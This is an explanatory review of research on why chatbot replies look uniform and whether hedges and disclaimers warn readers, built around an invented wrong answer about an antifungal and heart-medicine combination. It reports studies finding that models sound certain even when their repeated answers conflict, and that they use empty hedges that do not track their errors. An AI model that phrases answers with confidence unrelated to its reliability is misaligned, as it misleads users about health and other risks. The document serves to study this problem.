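# Stylistic uniformity in language model output and the effectiveness of warnings

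## How could uniform writing make a warning fail?

A large language model is a program that generates text one piece at a time, and chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on such models. Their replies tend to look alike, with an even tone, short paragraphs, bulleted lists and similar confidence whatever the subject. This sameness is called stylistic uniformity. It becomes a safety problem when a reply is wrong and carries some sign that it might be, because a reader may overlook a sign that looks like the text around it. Missing such a sign could be harmful when the question is about health, and *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) cites a poll in which 32% of US adults had used a general-purpose chatbot for health information or advice in the past year.

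Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether ibuprofen should be taken with food, what a drug's "half-life" means, and whether a rarely prescribed antifungal is safe to combine with a heart-rhythm medicine they already have. Each reply gives a one-sentence answer, then three bullet points, then an offer to explain more. The first two answers are correct. The third, that the combination is "probably fine at normal doses", is unreliable, but it has the same layout and tone as the others.

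The word "probably" is a hedge, a word or phrase inside an answer that weakens the writer's commitment to a claim. The notice below the chat window is a standing disclaimer, which stays the same for every answer. Zhou and colleagues give "AI can make mistakes" as the usual wording, in the style of ChatGPT and Gemini. Both are warnings in the broad sense of signals meant to make the reader check, doubt or not act on an answer. The antifungal reply is an out-of-scope answer, meaning that it answers a question on which the model is not reliable. Scope depends on reliability rather than subject matter, so the ibuprofen question, which is also medical, is in scope because the model handles it well.

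The three replies share a register, the way of writing that goes with a situation, including vocabulary, sentence form, tone and layout. Linguists distinguish register from style in the narrow sense, which is the language habit of a person or group. Yang and Carpuat (2025), in *Steering Large Language Models with Register Analysis for Arbitrary Style Transfer*, summarise the theory that the features of a register occur because they suit the situation and the purpose. A pharmacist might answer the ibuprofen question across the counter without looking up, then go quiet at the antifungal, consult a database and reply in slower, more qualified sentences. The customer learns something from the change before taking in the advice. If a chatbot's register stays the same when a question exceeds its competence, the reader loses that cue and has to rely on the explicit warning alone.

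Drug safety is plausibly an area where a model's competence falls short. Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026), in *LABEL*, checked Wikipedia articles and research abstracts on 574 drugs. These texts named 29% of the sampled conditions that the drugs treat but only 16% of the conditions that make them dangerous to take. The gap reappeared in a family of small open models. As size grew from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, accuracy on what a drug treats rose by 18.3 percentage points, while accuracy on who must avoid it rose by 5.0. The study didn't cover dangerous drug combinations, and commercial chatbots are far larger than the models it tested. Blotske, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Drug-drug interaction identification using large language models*, did study combinations, and found that three models picked out the interacting pair in 69% to 80% of lists of four to six drugs. Those models are now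 well behind the frontier, but the example needs only some question on which a model does worse than its tone suggests.

Readers also can't count on the answer itself to include a warning. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 patient questions to models released between 2022 and 2025 and looked for explicit statements that the model is not medically qualified. The share of answers with such a statement fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to 0.97% for the 2025 models. Across all years, the share was lowest for questions on medication safety and drug interactions, at 2.5%. The researchers did not count advice to see a doctor or hedges such as "probably", so their results do not show that the answers became more confident in every respect.

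### The stages a warning must pass

Researchers who study warnings on labels, machines and screens often use the communication-human information processing model, or C-HIP, which the psychologist Michael Wogalter developed with colleagues. In this model, a source sends a warning through a channel to a receiver, who processes it in steps. *Preface to the Special Issue* (Mayhorn and Wogalter, 2010) lists these steps as attention switch, attention maintenance, comprehension and memory, beliefs and attitudes, motivation and, if nothing has blocked the process, behaviour. A blog post at Communications of the ACM summarises them as whether a person sees a warning, understands it, believes it and is motivated to act on it. Cranor adapted C-HIP to computer security in *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop*. She notes that people can skip or repeat steps, and recommends her version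 as a checklist for finding where a warning failed.

Uniform writing most obviously makes a warning harder to notice. In their review *Research-based guidelines for warning design and evaluation*, Wogalter, Conzola and Smith-Jackson (2002) make getting noticed the first requirement of a warning, and tie it to salience, which is how strongly something stands out from its surroundings. Large bold print, colour and borders increase salience only against a background that lacks them, and visual clutter near a warning slows its detection. The "probably" in the antifungal answer sits mid-sentence in the same type as the words around it, and bold type would not help much if the model habitually puts key phrases in bold. Mayhorn and Wogalter count the other text on a label among the influences on how people process a warning, and the equivalent in a chatbot's reply is the rest of the answer.

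Cranor observes that designers easily miss this kind of failure because the warning did appear on the screen. She cites an eye-tracking study in which most people visiting secure websites never looked for the browser's padlock icon, although it worked as intended. A developer who searches chat logs for hedges could make the same mistake and conclude from the word "probably" that the reader had received a warning.

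A reader who notices the word may still misread it. Suppose the ibuprofen answer contains "ibuprofen may irritate the stomach" and the antifungal answer contains "this combination may affect heart rhythm". The first "may" means that some people get the irritation and others do not, which is well established. The second might refer to an equally well-established effect on the heart, or it might hide a lack of evidence behind the model's answer. When one register serves both purposes, the reader has to guess which is meant. A lone "may" or "probably" also does almost none of what Wogalter and colleagues recommend for a warning, which is to attract attention with a signal word, then identify the hazard, explain the consequences and tell people how to avoid them.

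Uniform warnings can also weaken belief, though more slowly. Cranor notes that people take an indicator less seriously after it has warned them when nothing was wrong. Someone who has seen "probably" on twenty answers that turned out fine has a reason to discount it on the twenty-first. The surrounding prose may also make a hedge less convincing, because one cautious word sits among several sentences that sound expert. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) points out, in a review of how people handle false output, that correct and invented answers can share the same fluency, confidence and coherence.

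Uniformity probably matters least when people have to act on a warning, because other obstacles matter more at that stage. An experiment by Zhou and colleagues largely ensured that participants noticed the warning. Of 500 participants, 384 went through cards describing the risks of language models, and they could rate each card's importance only after it had been displayed for five seconds. The other 116 saw only the standing disclaimer. Those who saw the cards took in the message and believed it. Their average trust in chatbots for health information was 2.73 on a five-point scale, against 3.13 for the others. But they were no more confident about deciding when to use a chatbot (3.85 against 3.97, a difference within chance). The study did not measure the decisions themselves. In *Safety Nudges* (2026), a study of warnings that appear during a chatbot conversation, participants likewise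 asked for something more specific. "I wish this would highlight what part is a hallucination," one wrote. Changing the warning's typeface or tone would not meet that request unless the system could also locate the error.

### Uninformative warnings and unnoticed ones

The hedge on the antifungal answer may not mean anything, although the argument so far has assumed that it does. A small calculation shows why this question has to be settled separately from whether anyone notices the hedge.

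Take 100 answers, of which 10 are wrong. If the model hedges all 100, a hedged answer is wrong 10% of the time, exactly as often as any answer. The reader has learned nothing from the hedge. Now let the model hedge 8 of the 10 wrong answers and 9 of the 90 right ones. Of the 17 hedged answers 8 are wrong, which is 47%. Of the 83 answers without a hedge 2 are wrong, or 2.4%. This second hedge is an informative warning, one that appears more often on wrong answers than on right ones. The ratio of the two rates gives its strength. Here the model hedges 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, a ratio of 8, so a hedge multiplies the odds of error by eight, from 1 to 9 up to 8 to 9. With blanket hedging both rates are 100%, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay where they were. (The 47% also depends on how common errors are, and falls as they become rarer.)

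All of this describes the text. To bring in the reader, suppose generously that every hedge a person notices leads to a check, and that every check exposes the error if there is one. Let *n* be the share of hedges the person notices. Under selective hedging, the number of wrong answers that slip through is

2 + 8 × (1 − *n*).

With selective hedging, 2 errors go uncaught if the reader notices every hedge, 6 if the reader notices half, and 10 if the reader notices none. All 10 also go uncaught under blanket hedging when the reader has given up checking. The harm is the same, but the remedies are different. Selective hedges that go unnoticed need to be more visible. Making blanket hedges more visible, for example with red type, would not help, because a reader who noticed every hedge would have to check all 100 answers to find the 10 errors. Checking 17 answers at random would find fewer than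 2 errors on average, while 17 checks guided by selective hedges would find 8.

A standing disclaimer appears beside the ibuprofen answer and the antifungal answer alike, so it cannot help people choose which of the three replies to look up. It might still make them more careful with chatbots in general.

A warning can be just as indiscriminate when a model writes a new one for each case. In *Evaluating a large language model (ChatGPT-5) for detecting potential drug–drug interactions*, Ceylan, Ekin and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5, as it stood in September 2025, the medication lists of 101 intensive-care patients and asked for major or contraindicated interactions only. The reference software found no interaction of that severity for 17 patients, but the model raised at least one alert for all 17. A doctor who knew only that the model had raised an alert could not have picked out these patients.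 Of the model's 726 alerts, 349 concerned combinations for which the reference listed no interaction at all. These warnings were about the drugs, not the reliability of the model's own answer. The paper's counts are also inconsistent, since it reports a median of zero interactions per patient from the reference software but says that 84 of the 101 patients had a serious one, so the study serves better as an illustration than as a measurement.

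Uniform writing could make warnings uninformative or cause readers to miss them. If a model writes "generally" and "may" out of habit, these hedges will appear in right and wrong answers alike and won't help readers tell them apart. If the model hedges in the right places but words and formats the hedges like everything else, readers may not notice them. The first failure can also lead to the second through habituation, the weakening of a response to a stimulus that is repeated without consequence.

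Most experiments cannot show why a warning failed. Blanchard and colleagues separate skepticism (recognising that an answer may need checking) from verification (checking it) and reliance (letting it affect a decision). According to their table of 18 studies, all 18 examine reliance, 6 examine verification and only 2 examine skepticism. When people in such a study go along with a wrong answer despite a warning, the result looks the same whether they missed the warning, misread it, disbelieved it or found checking too much trouble.

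### A strong and a weak form of the hypothesis

The idea that uniform style defeats warnings comes in two strengths, and they call for different evidence.

The strong form of this claim is that readers do not see hedges at all when they are written in the same register as the rest of the answer. An easy test is to show two groups the same antifungal answer, one with "probably" and one without, and compare how many people act on it. A reliable difference would count against the strong form, since a word that nobody sees cannot change what anybody does. It would also count against the strong form if people remembered the hedge in a surprise quiz afterwards; Wogalter and colleagues describe recall after a single exposure as a standard measure of whether a warning got its message across. Finding no difference in behaviour would be weaker evidence for the strong form, because people may see a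 hedge and disregard it. To support the strong form, a study would need to find both that behaviour did not change and that readers could not recall the hedge.

The weak form holds that sameness reduces the effect of a hedge without eliminating it. Testing this requires varying the contrast between the hedge and its surroundings. Comparing a hedged answer with an unhedged one is not enough, because even a large difference would not show how much larger the effect would have been if the hedge had stood out. One group could read "probably fine at normal doses" in the usual bulleted layout, after several answers with the same structure, while another reads the same words in an answer that visibly breaks the pattern. If both groups notice the hedge equally often and act on the answer equally often, in a study large enough to detect a modest difference, that would be evidence against the weak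 form.

Even with that design, a sudden change of register might alarm people regardless of the wording, and make them distrust a correct answer as readily as a wrong one. The experiment would therefore need both correct and incorrect answers in each layout. Reducing overreliance, which means acting on a model's wrong answers, would be little gain if people also stopped acting on its correct ones.

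## How uniform is the writing of language models?

The antifungal example assumes that a chatbot answers in the same manner whether or not it can handle the question. Testing this would require collecting one model's answers to many different questions and measuring how much the writing varies. Linguists have suitable tools, but they have mostly used them to study related questions, such as how much models' prose differs from human prose, or how similar a model's answers are when someone asks it the same question twice.

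### Measuring style by counting grammar

The most common tool is multidimensional analysis, which the linguist Douglas Biber introduced in 1988. A program counts 67 features in each text, most of them grammatical, such as past-tense verbs, third-person pronouns and nominalisations (nouns formed from verbs or adjectives, like "development"). A statistical technique called factor analysis then combines features that rise and fall together across a large collection of texts into a single dimension. For example, past-tense verbs and third-person pronouns are both common in stories and rare in legal contracts, so their counts go into the same dimension.

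*How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Biber found six dimensions in a collection of 23 registers and named each after what its features usually do in a text. One dimension separates narrative from non-narrative writing. Another runs from involved writing, like a chat between friends, to informational writing, like an encyclopedia entry. Every feature has a weight on each dimension, positive or negative depending on which end it belongs to, and a text's score is the sum of its weighted feature counts. A text message about ibuprofen and the drug's package leaflet would have very different scores on the involved–informational dimension, even though they share a subject.

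### Grammar and vocabulary

Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, used these dimensions to test 16 models. They split British English texts of many genres in two, gave a model the first 500 words, asked it to continue in the same style, and compared the result with the human author's own continuation. Because people's style also changes within a text, they measured each model's deviation against the variation between the two human-written halves.

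Most models deviated in the same directions. Their continuations were more informational and less abstract than the originals, and they named things explicitly where people had relied on the situation to make the meaning clear. The models matched the originals more closely on narrative. In Czech, which makes up far less of the training data, the deviations were much larger, and the best model deviated about as much as the worst models did in English.

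Texts can share a stylistic lean without becoming uniform. If a model made every text more informational by a fixed amount, a diary would differ from a tax guide as much as before, and readers could still tell them apart. Readers lose the differences in style as a cue only if the texts move closer together. Milička and colleagues saw both patterns. An older OpenAI model, davinci-002, shifted texts of all genres fairly evenly. The chat version of Meta's Llama 3.1 failed completely on some texts, which clustered around the same point on two of the six dimensions.

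Nieth and colleagues measured the spread directly in seven open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. The models wrote everyday conversation, introductions to research papers, how-to articles, short stories and news reports. The prompts described the situation, such as who was talking and about what, and left the model to work out the fitting register. This is closer to ordinary chatbot use than asking a model to continue a sample of text. When the researchers added up the variances of all 67 features, the models' texts generally varied less than the human ones in four of the five registers, although two of the seven models were within the human range for research introductions. In conversation, the models varied more than people, which doesn't fit the idea that models make everything they write more uniform.

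Those variances describe texts within one register. The pharmacist who goes quiet at the antifungal question is changing register, so the difference between registers matters more. In *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human*, Dentella, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 for college essays and encyclopedia entries on the same topics as 50 human essays and 50 Wikipedia articles. They counted 27 function words, small grammatical words such as "the", "of" and "not". The human essays and articles differed clearly on both main dimensions of variation in these counts. The model's essays and entries were indistinguishable on the first dimension and only weakly different on the second. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, and a current model might well separate the two registers better.

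Models also carry vocabulary from one genre into another. In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) gave six models the openings of 12,000 texts, including news, academic papers, fiction and television scripts, and asked for 500 more words in the same style. The word "tapestry", which is fairly ordinary in a novel but which people seldom use in a news report, appeared in 23% of GPT-4o's continuations. GPT-4o also used nominalisations at 2.1 times the human rate and present participial clauses (as in "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring") at 5.3 times the human rate.

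Language models tend towards dense, impersonal prose even when a person supplies the draft. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that essays people wrote with a model had half as many pronouns as those they wrote alone, and that models removed 31% to 56% of the pronouns when asked for only minimal edits.

### Where the house style comes from

A base model has only learned to continue text from a very large collection. To turn it into a chatbot, developers train it further on examples of requests with good answers, and usually on judgements of which of two answers is better. This further training is often called instruction tuning, and most of the evidence points to it as the main source of the models' shared style.

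Reinhart and colleagues found that the base versions of Llama 3 used most grammatical features at about the human rate, while the instruction-tuned versions departed from that rate in the same direction as GPT-4o. Milička and colleagues got their best overall result from the base version of Llama 3.1, whose continuations differed from the originals about as much as the two halves of a human text differ from each other. GPT-3.5 in its text-completion mode, which OpenAI had also tuned to follow instructions, did very well at one setting and came second to last at another. This is only an apparent exception, because GPT-3.5 in that mode isn't a base model, as Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) point out in *AI Brown and AI Koditex*.

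Base models learn to continue text, so these two experiments give them an advantage. Gude, Santos-Rios and colleagues (2026), in *More Aligned, Less Diverse?*, compared English news text instead and found that newer tuned models vary their grammar, and especially their vocabulary, less than older untuned ones. Because the models differ in both age and tuning, the comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

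In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) followed two open models, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, through successive stages of training. Many of each model's characteristic habits became pronounced in the first stage of tuning, when the model learned from example answers. Later stages strengthened some habits, including headings and stock opening and closing phrases, and evened out others. Tuning therefore gives each model a settled way of answering rather than pushing all models towards a single style. Someone who uses only one chatbot would notice its settled way of answering.

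### Empty hesitancy and evenly spread rhetoric

Grammatical counts are a poor measure of how sure a text sounds. *Saying More Than They Know* (Bakhshi, 2026) examines this in 225 argumentative texts, 75 each by human experts, human non-experts and language models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). The paper separates hedges that give a degree of likelihood or a source of evidence, such as "probably" or "judging by the biopsy results", from what it calls performed hesitancy. Performed hesitancy means phrases that sound humble without specifying what is uncertain or why, such as calling a relationship "deeply nuanced" or saying that something holds "from a certain perspective".

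The models' texts contained 0.114 of these empty gestures per sentence, or about one every nine sentences. This was about twice the rate in the texts by experts (0.057) and non-experts (0.058). The models used 0.242 substantive hedges per sentence, which falls between the non-experts' 0.182 and the experts' 0.283. These counts don't measure whether the models put their substantive hedges in the right places, but frequent empty gestures could add to readers' habituation.

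Bakhshi also measured how evenly each text spreads its rhetorical devices, such as rhetorical questions and runs of three parallel phrases. The assumption is that experts save them for the points where an argument is under strain, whereas a writer working from habit scatters them everywhere. The measure is normalised entropy. Cut the text into *K* windows of up to 50 words, and let *p*₁ be the share of all the devices that falls in the first window, *p*₂ the share in the second, and so on. Then

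*H* = −(*p*₁ log₂ *p*₁ + *p*₂ log₂ *p*₂ + … + *p*ₖ log₂ *p*ₖ) / log₂ *K*,

where *p*ₖ is the share in the last window and an empty window counts as zero. Take a text with four windows and two devices in each. Every share is 1/4, the top of the fraction comes to 2, and dividing by log₂ 4, which is also 2, gives 1, the most even spread possible. If all eight devices are in the first window, its share is 1, and since log₂ 1 is 0 the result is 0.

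The models' texts averaged 0.753 and the experts' 0.666. The difference is modest, although it is unlikely to be due to chance. For comparison, a text with 5, 2, 1 and 0 devices in its four windows scores 0.65, and moving one device from the second window to the empty one raises the score to 0.77. The models' texts also varied less on this measure, with a standard deviation of 0.083 against 0.143 for the experts' texts.

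Part of the gap may come from the formula. A text with fewer devices than windows can't score 1, however evenly the devices are spread. For example, a text with ten devices and 30 windows can score at most 0.68. Bakhshi lists counts for three devices. Experts and models averaged about the same total of these (9.7 and 9.6 per text), but the number of rhetorical questions varied far more between the experts' texts. Essays with very few devices would lower the experts' average score and increase the spread of their scores.

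The set-up also has weaknesses. A language model did the labelling, with no formal check against human coders, and argumentative essays are very different from answers about medicines. Every model text came from one template, which asked for 1,500 words, a clear position, a counterargument and honest engagement with uncertainty, while the human texts came from a range of magazines and websites. A common template would make texts more alike whoever wrote them. Bakhshi thinks that the request for honesty probably reduced the empty gestures, but it could just as easily have produced some of them, since a model asked to engage with uncertainty in an essay on ethics may use phrases like "deeply nuanced".

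### Headings, bullets and length

Readers probably notice layout first. Qiu and colleagues had eight people rate how similar pairs of chatbot answers were in form. The ratings followed the use of lists more closely than any of the other 24 features measured. Answer length, headings and paragraphing also mattered.

Chatbots add much of this formatting without being asked. *MDEval* (2025) describes GPT-4o doing so with headings, bold type and lists, and *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) collects similar reports from developers, including bullet points in reply to casual questions. Models also tend to write at length. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026), which compared peer reviews of research papers, human reviews averaged 155 words, while the averages for 12 models ranged from 194 to 516.

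Chatbots format their answers to thousands of different questions consistently enough that a classifier can often tell them apart by formatting alone. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) replaced every word in the answers of five chatbots with "xxx", leaving only the headings, bullets, numbering, bold type, italics and code blocks. A classifier still identified the right chatbot 73% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. With four base models, the same method reached only 38.5%, compared with 25% from guessing, probably because base models mostly write plain text.

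A recognisable layout may still change with the question. Qiu and colleagues put 279 open-ended questions to 18 models at least 30 times each and compared pairs of answers. In the table of their results, 0 means paired answers always match on a feature, and higher numbers mean more mismatches. The random pairs mix models and questions.

| Feature | Same model, same question | Different models, same question | Random pairs |
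|---|---|---|---|
| Headings | 0.080 | 0.404 | 0.507 |
| Stock opening phrase | 0.068 | 0.324 | 0.357 |
| Stock closing phrase | 0.100 | 0.304 | 0.327 |
| Lists | 0.072 | 0.161 | 0.368 |

When two models answer the same question, their use of headings differs nearly as often as it does between two answers picked at random, but one model's answers to the same question hardly ever differ in this way. Headings therefore seem to depend mostly on the model, as do stock openings and closings. Lists depend more on the question. If this is right, the ibuprofen and antifungal answers would probably share their headings and closing offer of help, while the use of bullet points would vary with the kind of question. The inference is indirect because the researchers didn't compare one model's answers to different questions, which is the comparison closest to what a user sees.

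The same study suggests that individual models are varying their writing less. Across five families of open models with a release in each year from 2024 to 2026, repeated answers to the same question became more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly. Answers from different families became less alike on 14 of 21. Lists were an exception, with mismatches between families falling by 40%. Qiu and colleagues mostly used small models, partly to keep costs down, and warn that larger commercial models may behave differently.

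*The Clinical Fingerprint* (Ayadi, 2026) compares doctors' written replies to 200 patients' questions from a consultation website with the replies of three open models. Doctors wrote 0.94 subordinate clauses for each main clause (such as "Take two tablets"), while the models wrote between 1.24 and 1.66. Ayadi concludes from this ratio, not from the layout of the replies, that general-purpose models often "bury critical advice". Doctors also used more connecting words such as "therefore" and "however", while the models tended to list separate facts.

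The ratio doesn't measure where in a reply the crucial instruction appeared, and no patients took part, so it is a guess that they would have had more trouble finding it. All three models had fewer than 10 billion parameters, and much larger ones may write more directly. The antifungal reply in the first section gave its answer in one sentence at the top, so the answer wasn't buried.

### A default that instructions can change

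Models can change their style when asked. The models Sun and colleagues tested complied with requests for plain text without lists or bold type, and for a single paragraph of at most 100 words. When Dentella and colleagues reworded their prompts, GPT-3.5's essays and encyclopedia entries became distinct from each other, though less so than those written by humans.

A system prompt, the instructions a developer places before a conversation, can also have a large effect on style. When Milička and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the long system prompt that ChatGPT was using in late 2023, its style was closer to that of GPT-4 and GPT-4o than to its own style under a short prompt. Sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, made no systematic difference.

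Prompting changes a model's grammar and vocabulary less than its layout. When four open models were asked for plain text, a classifier could still tell which one had written an answer 91% of the time, down from 96%. *Visual Fingerprints for LLM Generation Comparison* (2026) reports that asking GPT-4o to write like an average person and hide its skill made its stories only slightly more like human ones. Nieth and colleagues put up to three human texts into the prompt as examples, but the improvement was usually minor.

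The uniformity is therefore best understood as a default. A sentence of instruction often overrides it for layout and length, and a model that drops its bullet points on request could also drop them for the antifungal question if told to. Finer grammatical habits are harder to change, at least in the models tested so far, most of which date from 2023 to 2025.

### The style of right and wrong answers

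None of these studies compares the writing in a model's reliable and unreliable answers, which is the comparison needed to test the hypothesis. Wrong answers might be longer, or contain more nominalisations and fewer specific references. If so, the style would already contain a cue, even if most readers missed it. But if a classifier given only grammar and layout could identify wrong answers no better than chance, the style would contain no such cue.

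Ayadi found that Llama 3.1 8B sounded almost as certain as the doctors, scoring 0.73 against their 0.75 on an automatic measure, although 6.4% of its claims contradicted theirs. Mistral 7B sounded less certain, at 0.63, and contradicted the doctors in 2.7% of its claims. The model that sounds more certain can therefore be the less reliable one, but these results don't show whether Llama sounded any different in the claims it got wrong.

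*What Makes a Good Query?* (2026) examined nearly 370,000 questions and found that underspecified questions and those with deeply nested clauses were associated with a higher risk of false answers. That might help a developer predict where a model will fail, but a user reading the reply needs to know whether a false answer looks any different from a true one.

The missing study would not be hard to run. Question sets with known answers already exist, and programs can count both Biber's features and formatting marks. The main difficulty is that hard questions probably get longer and more elaborate answers whether or not the model gets them right. Researchers would have to compare right and wrong answers to questions of similar subject and difficulty, or they might measure how style varies with difficulty rather than with correctness.

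## Does a model's wording show how likely it is to be wrong?

A hedge is meant to show that an answer is more likely to be wrong. On short factual questions, though, a model's wording often doesn't distinguish wrong answers from right ones unless someone tells the model to hedge.

*Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on SimpleQA, a set of difficult questions with short answers. It used a small program trained on people's ratings to convert the wording of each answer into a confidence score, then calculated how likely a randomly chosen right answer was to sound more confident than a randomly chosen wrong one. The result would be 0.5 if wording carried no information and 1 if right answers always sounded more confident. GPT-5 scored 0.50 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.62. When told to hedge if uncertain, GPT-5 scored 0.53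 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.82. Refusals to answer counted as zero confidence, so some of Claude's gain may come from saying "I don't know" rather than from hedging. Both models are more than a year old.

### Faithful and factual calibration

A model's hedges can fail to track its errors in two ways. The model may give the same wrong answer every time, so that its behaviour shows no uncertainty for a hedge to express. Or its answers may change from one attempt to the next while the wording stays equally sure. Researchers have a separate measure for each problem. Factual calibration means that expressed confidence matches accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are right. Faithful calibration means that the confidence a model's words express matches the confidence estimated from its behaviour.

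The usual way to estimate a model's own confidence is to ask it the same question repeatedly, since models choose their words partly at random and the answers can differ. In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) collected 20 extra answers to each question and had another model check them against each claim in the original answer. The confidence in a claim was the average score across the extra answers, with support counted as 1, an unclear case as 0.5 and a contradiction as 0.

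Suppose the original answer says that the antifungal combination is safe. Of 20 further answers, 12 agree, 6 disagree and 2 don't address the point. Counting each disagreement as 1 and each answer that doesn't address the point as 0.5, the average is 7/20, or 0.35, so the confidence is 0.65. If people take "probably fine" to mean about 0.7, that wording is faithful to within 0.05. A flat "this is fine", which sounds like 1.0, is off by 0.35. But if all 20 answers repeat the same mistake, the estimated confidence is 1 and the flat assertion is perfectly faithful, so faithful calibration doesn't protect against errors that a model makes consistently.

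Without an instruction to hedge, the 16 models in *MetaFaith* averaged between 0.36 and 0.54 for faithfulness, which measures how well the certainty of a model's wording matches its confidence, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The score weights every level of confidence equally, so a model that always sounded certain would score 0.5, because its error would fall steadily from 1 at zero confidence to 0 at full confidence. The models scored close to this because they sounded certain nearly all the time, even when their repeated answers conflicted. Instructions to express uncertainty raised the averages to between 0.50 and 0.62 when the best-performing instruction was used for each model and dataset.

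By the same arithmetic, a model that made every answer sound 50% sure would be off by 0.25 on average and score 0.75, well above all 16 models. A good faithfulness score is therefore informative only alongside evidence that the model's wording changes with its confidence.

### Which hedge a model picks

These scores depend on how people understand each phrase. A model might use "perhaps" when its repeated answers nearly all agree, which would mislead a newcomer but could still help someone who had learned its habits. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether models have a consistent private vocabulary of this kind. For each hedge they calculated the marker internal confidence, or MIC, which is the model's average confidence in the sentences where it uses that hedge:

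MIC = (*c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*ₛ) / *S*.

Here *S* is the number of sentences containing the hedge in the model's answers to one dataset, and each *c* is the estimated confidence in one of those sentences, which is 1 minus the share of repeated answers that contradict it. Suppose a model writes "probably" in three sentences, and of ten repeated answers, one contradicts the first sentence, three contradict the second and five contradict the third. The confidences are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, so the MIC is 0.7. If "possibly" appears in two sentences with confidences of 0.8 and 0.6, its MIC is also 0.7, so even a reader who knew this model's habits would learn nothing about its confidence from its choice between the two words.

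Liu and Cohan tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 datasets and told them to use at most one hedge per sentence when uncertain. Each model's different hedges corresponded to nearly the same confidence. The spread, measured as the standard deviation of a model's MICs divided by their mean, ranged from 0.08 to 0.29 across models and was 0.16 for GPT-5. If GPT-5's hedges averaged a confidence of 0.8, their standard deviation would be about 0.13.

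One possible explanation is that the models were confident about almost everything, so their hedging had little reason to vary. Liu and Cohan reject this because the estimated confidence generally ranged from 0 to 1 within each task. But a range depends only on the lowest and highest values, so most sentences could still have been close to 1.

The meaning of a hedge also changed with the subject. Predictions of GPT-5's confidence based on its MICs from one part of a dataset were off by an average of 0.11 on another part of the same dataset, and by 0.26 on a different dataset. A user who had learned what "likely" meant in a model's answers about history could be misled by the same word in its answers about medicines.

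The ranking of hedges looked more stable when Liu and Cohan counted "no hedge" as one of the markers. They ordered each model's hedges by MIC on every dataset and compared the orders using a rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Most of the correlations fell sharply when they left "no hedge" out.

| Model | Rank correlation with unhedged sentences | Without them |
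|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.46 | 0.18 |

When there are few markers, a single one can have this effect. Suppose "likely", "probably" and "possibly" rank first, second and third on one dataset, and the last two swap places on another. The correlation between the two rankings is 0.5. Adding unhedged sentences at the top of both raises it to 0.8, although the order of the hedges is no more consistent than before. For most of these models, then, a reader can learn much more from whether a sentence is hedged than from which hedge it uses. The smallest Qwen model is an exception that the researchers don't explain.

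Liu and Cohan also found that the largest mismatches between wording and confidence involved hedges with a high MIC. They suggest that models may produce these mild hedges automatically and use more tentative ones only when they are uncertain. If so, "I'm really not sure" deserves more attention than "likely".

Models might hedge vaguely because they lack a usable estimate of their confidence, or because they are bad at putting one into words. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) tested the wording alone by giving nine models lists of probability estimates for events such as a flood or a severe allergic reaction to a painkiller. Each model had to choose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how uncertain the estimate was. The score measured how well the order of the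 phrases followed the order of the numbers, with a deduction for phrases that a model never used.

GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for likelihood but 0.37 for uncertainty, and no model scored above 0.40 for uncertainty. In the antifungal case, likelihood would be the chance of a dangerous heart rhythm, and uncertainty would depend on whether that figure came from a large trial or three case reports. Stating the key numbers in the prompt didn't help, so the models seem to have trouble choosing the words.

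The uncertainty test was rather harsh. For probabilities near 50%, the standard deviation of the estimates ranged from less than 2 to about 7 percentage points. A careful person might call all of these "somewhat certain" and would get a lower score for it. When Cerda-Mardini and colleagues tried a different measure of spread, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57, still far below its score for likelihood.

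### What readers take a hedge to mean

Consistent wording would be of limited use if different readers understood it differently. Tao and colleagues give the example "I believe the answer is apple", which one person might reasonably read as 30% confidence and another as 70%. They still used a single average for each phrase.

In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) had GPT-5 mini write answers to multiple-choice questions at four levels of certainty in seven languages, then selected 80 answers per language. Ten native speakers of each language read the answers and used two sliders to mark the lowest and highest chance the AI seemed to give its answer of being right. Excluding people who failed attention checks left about 5,000 judgements.

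| Language | Average lowest chance | Average highest chance | Answers on which readers split into two groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 38.7% | 61.3% | 13.75% |
| French | 37.2% | 62.5% | 5% |
| German | 36.5% | 60.8% | 3.75% |
| Italian | 47.2% | 68.8% | 13.75% |
| Hindi | 39.0% | 68.0% | 12.5% |
| Japanese | 34.3% | 59.9% | 25% |
| Chinese | 41.3% | 65.6% | 1.25% |

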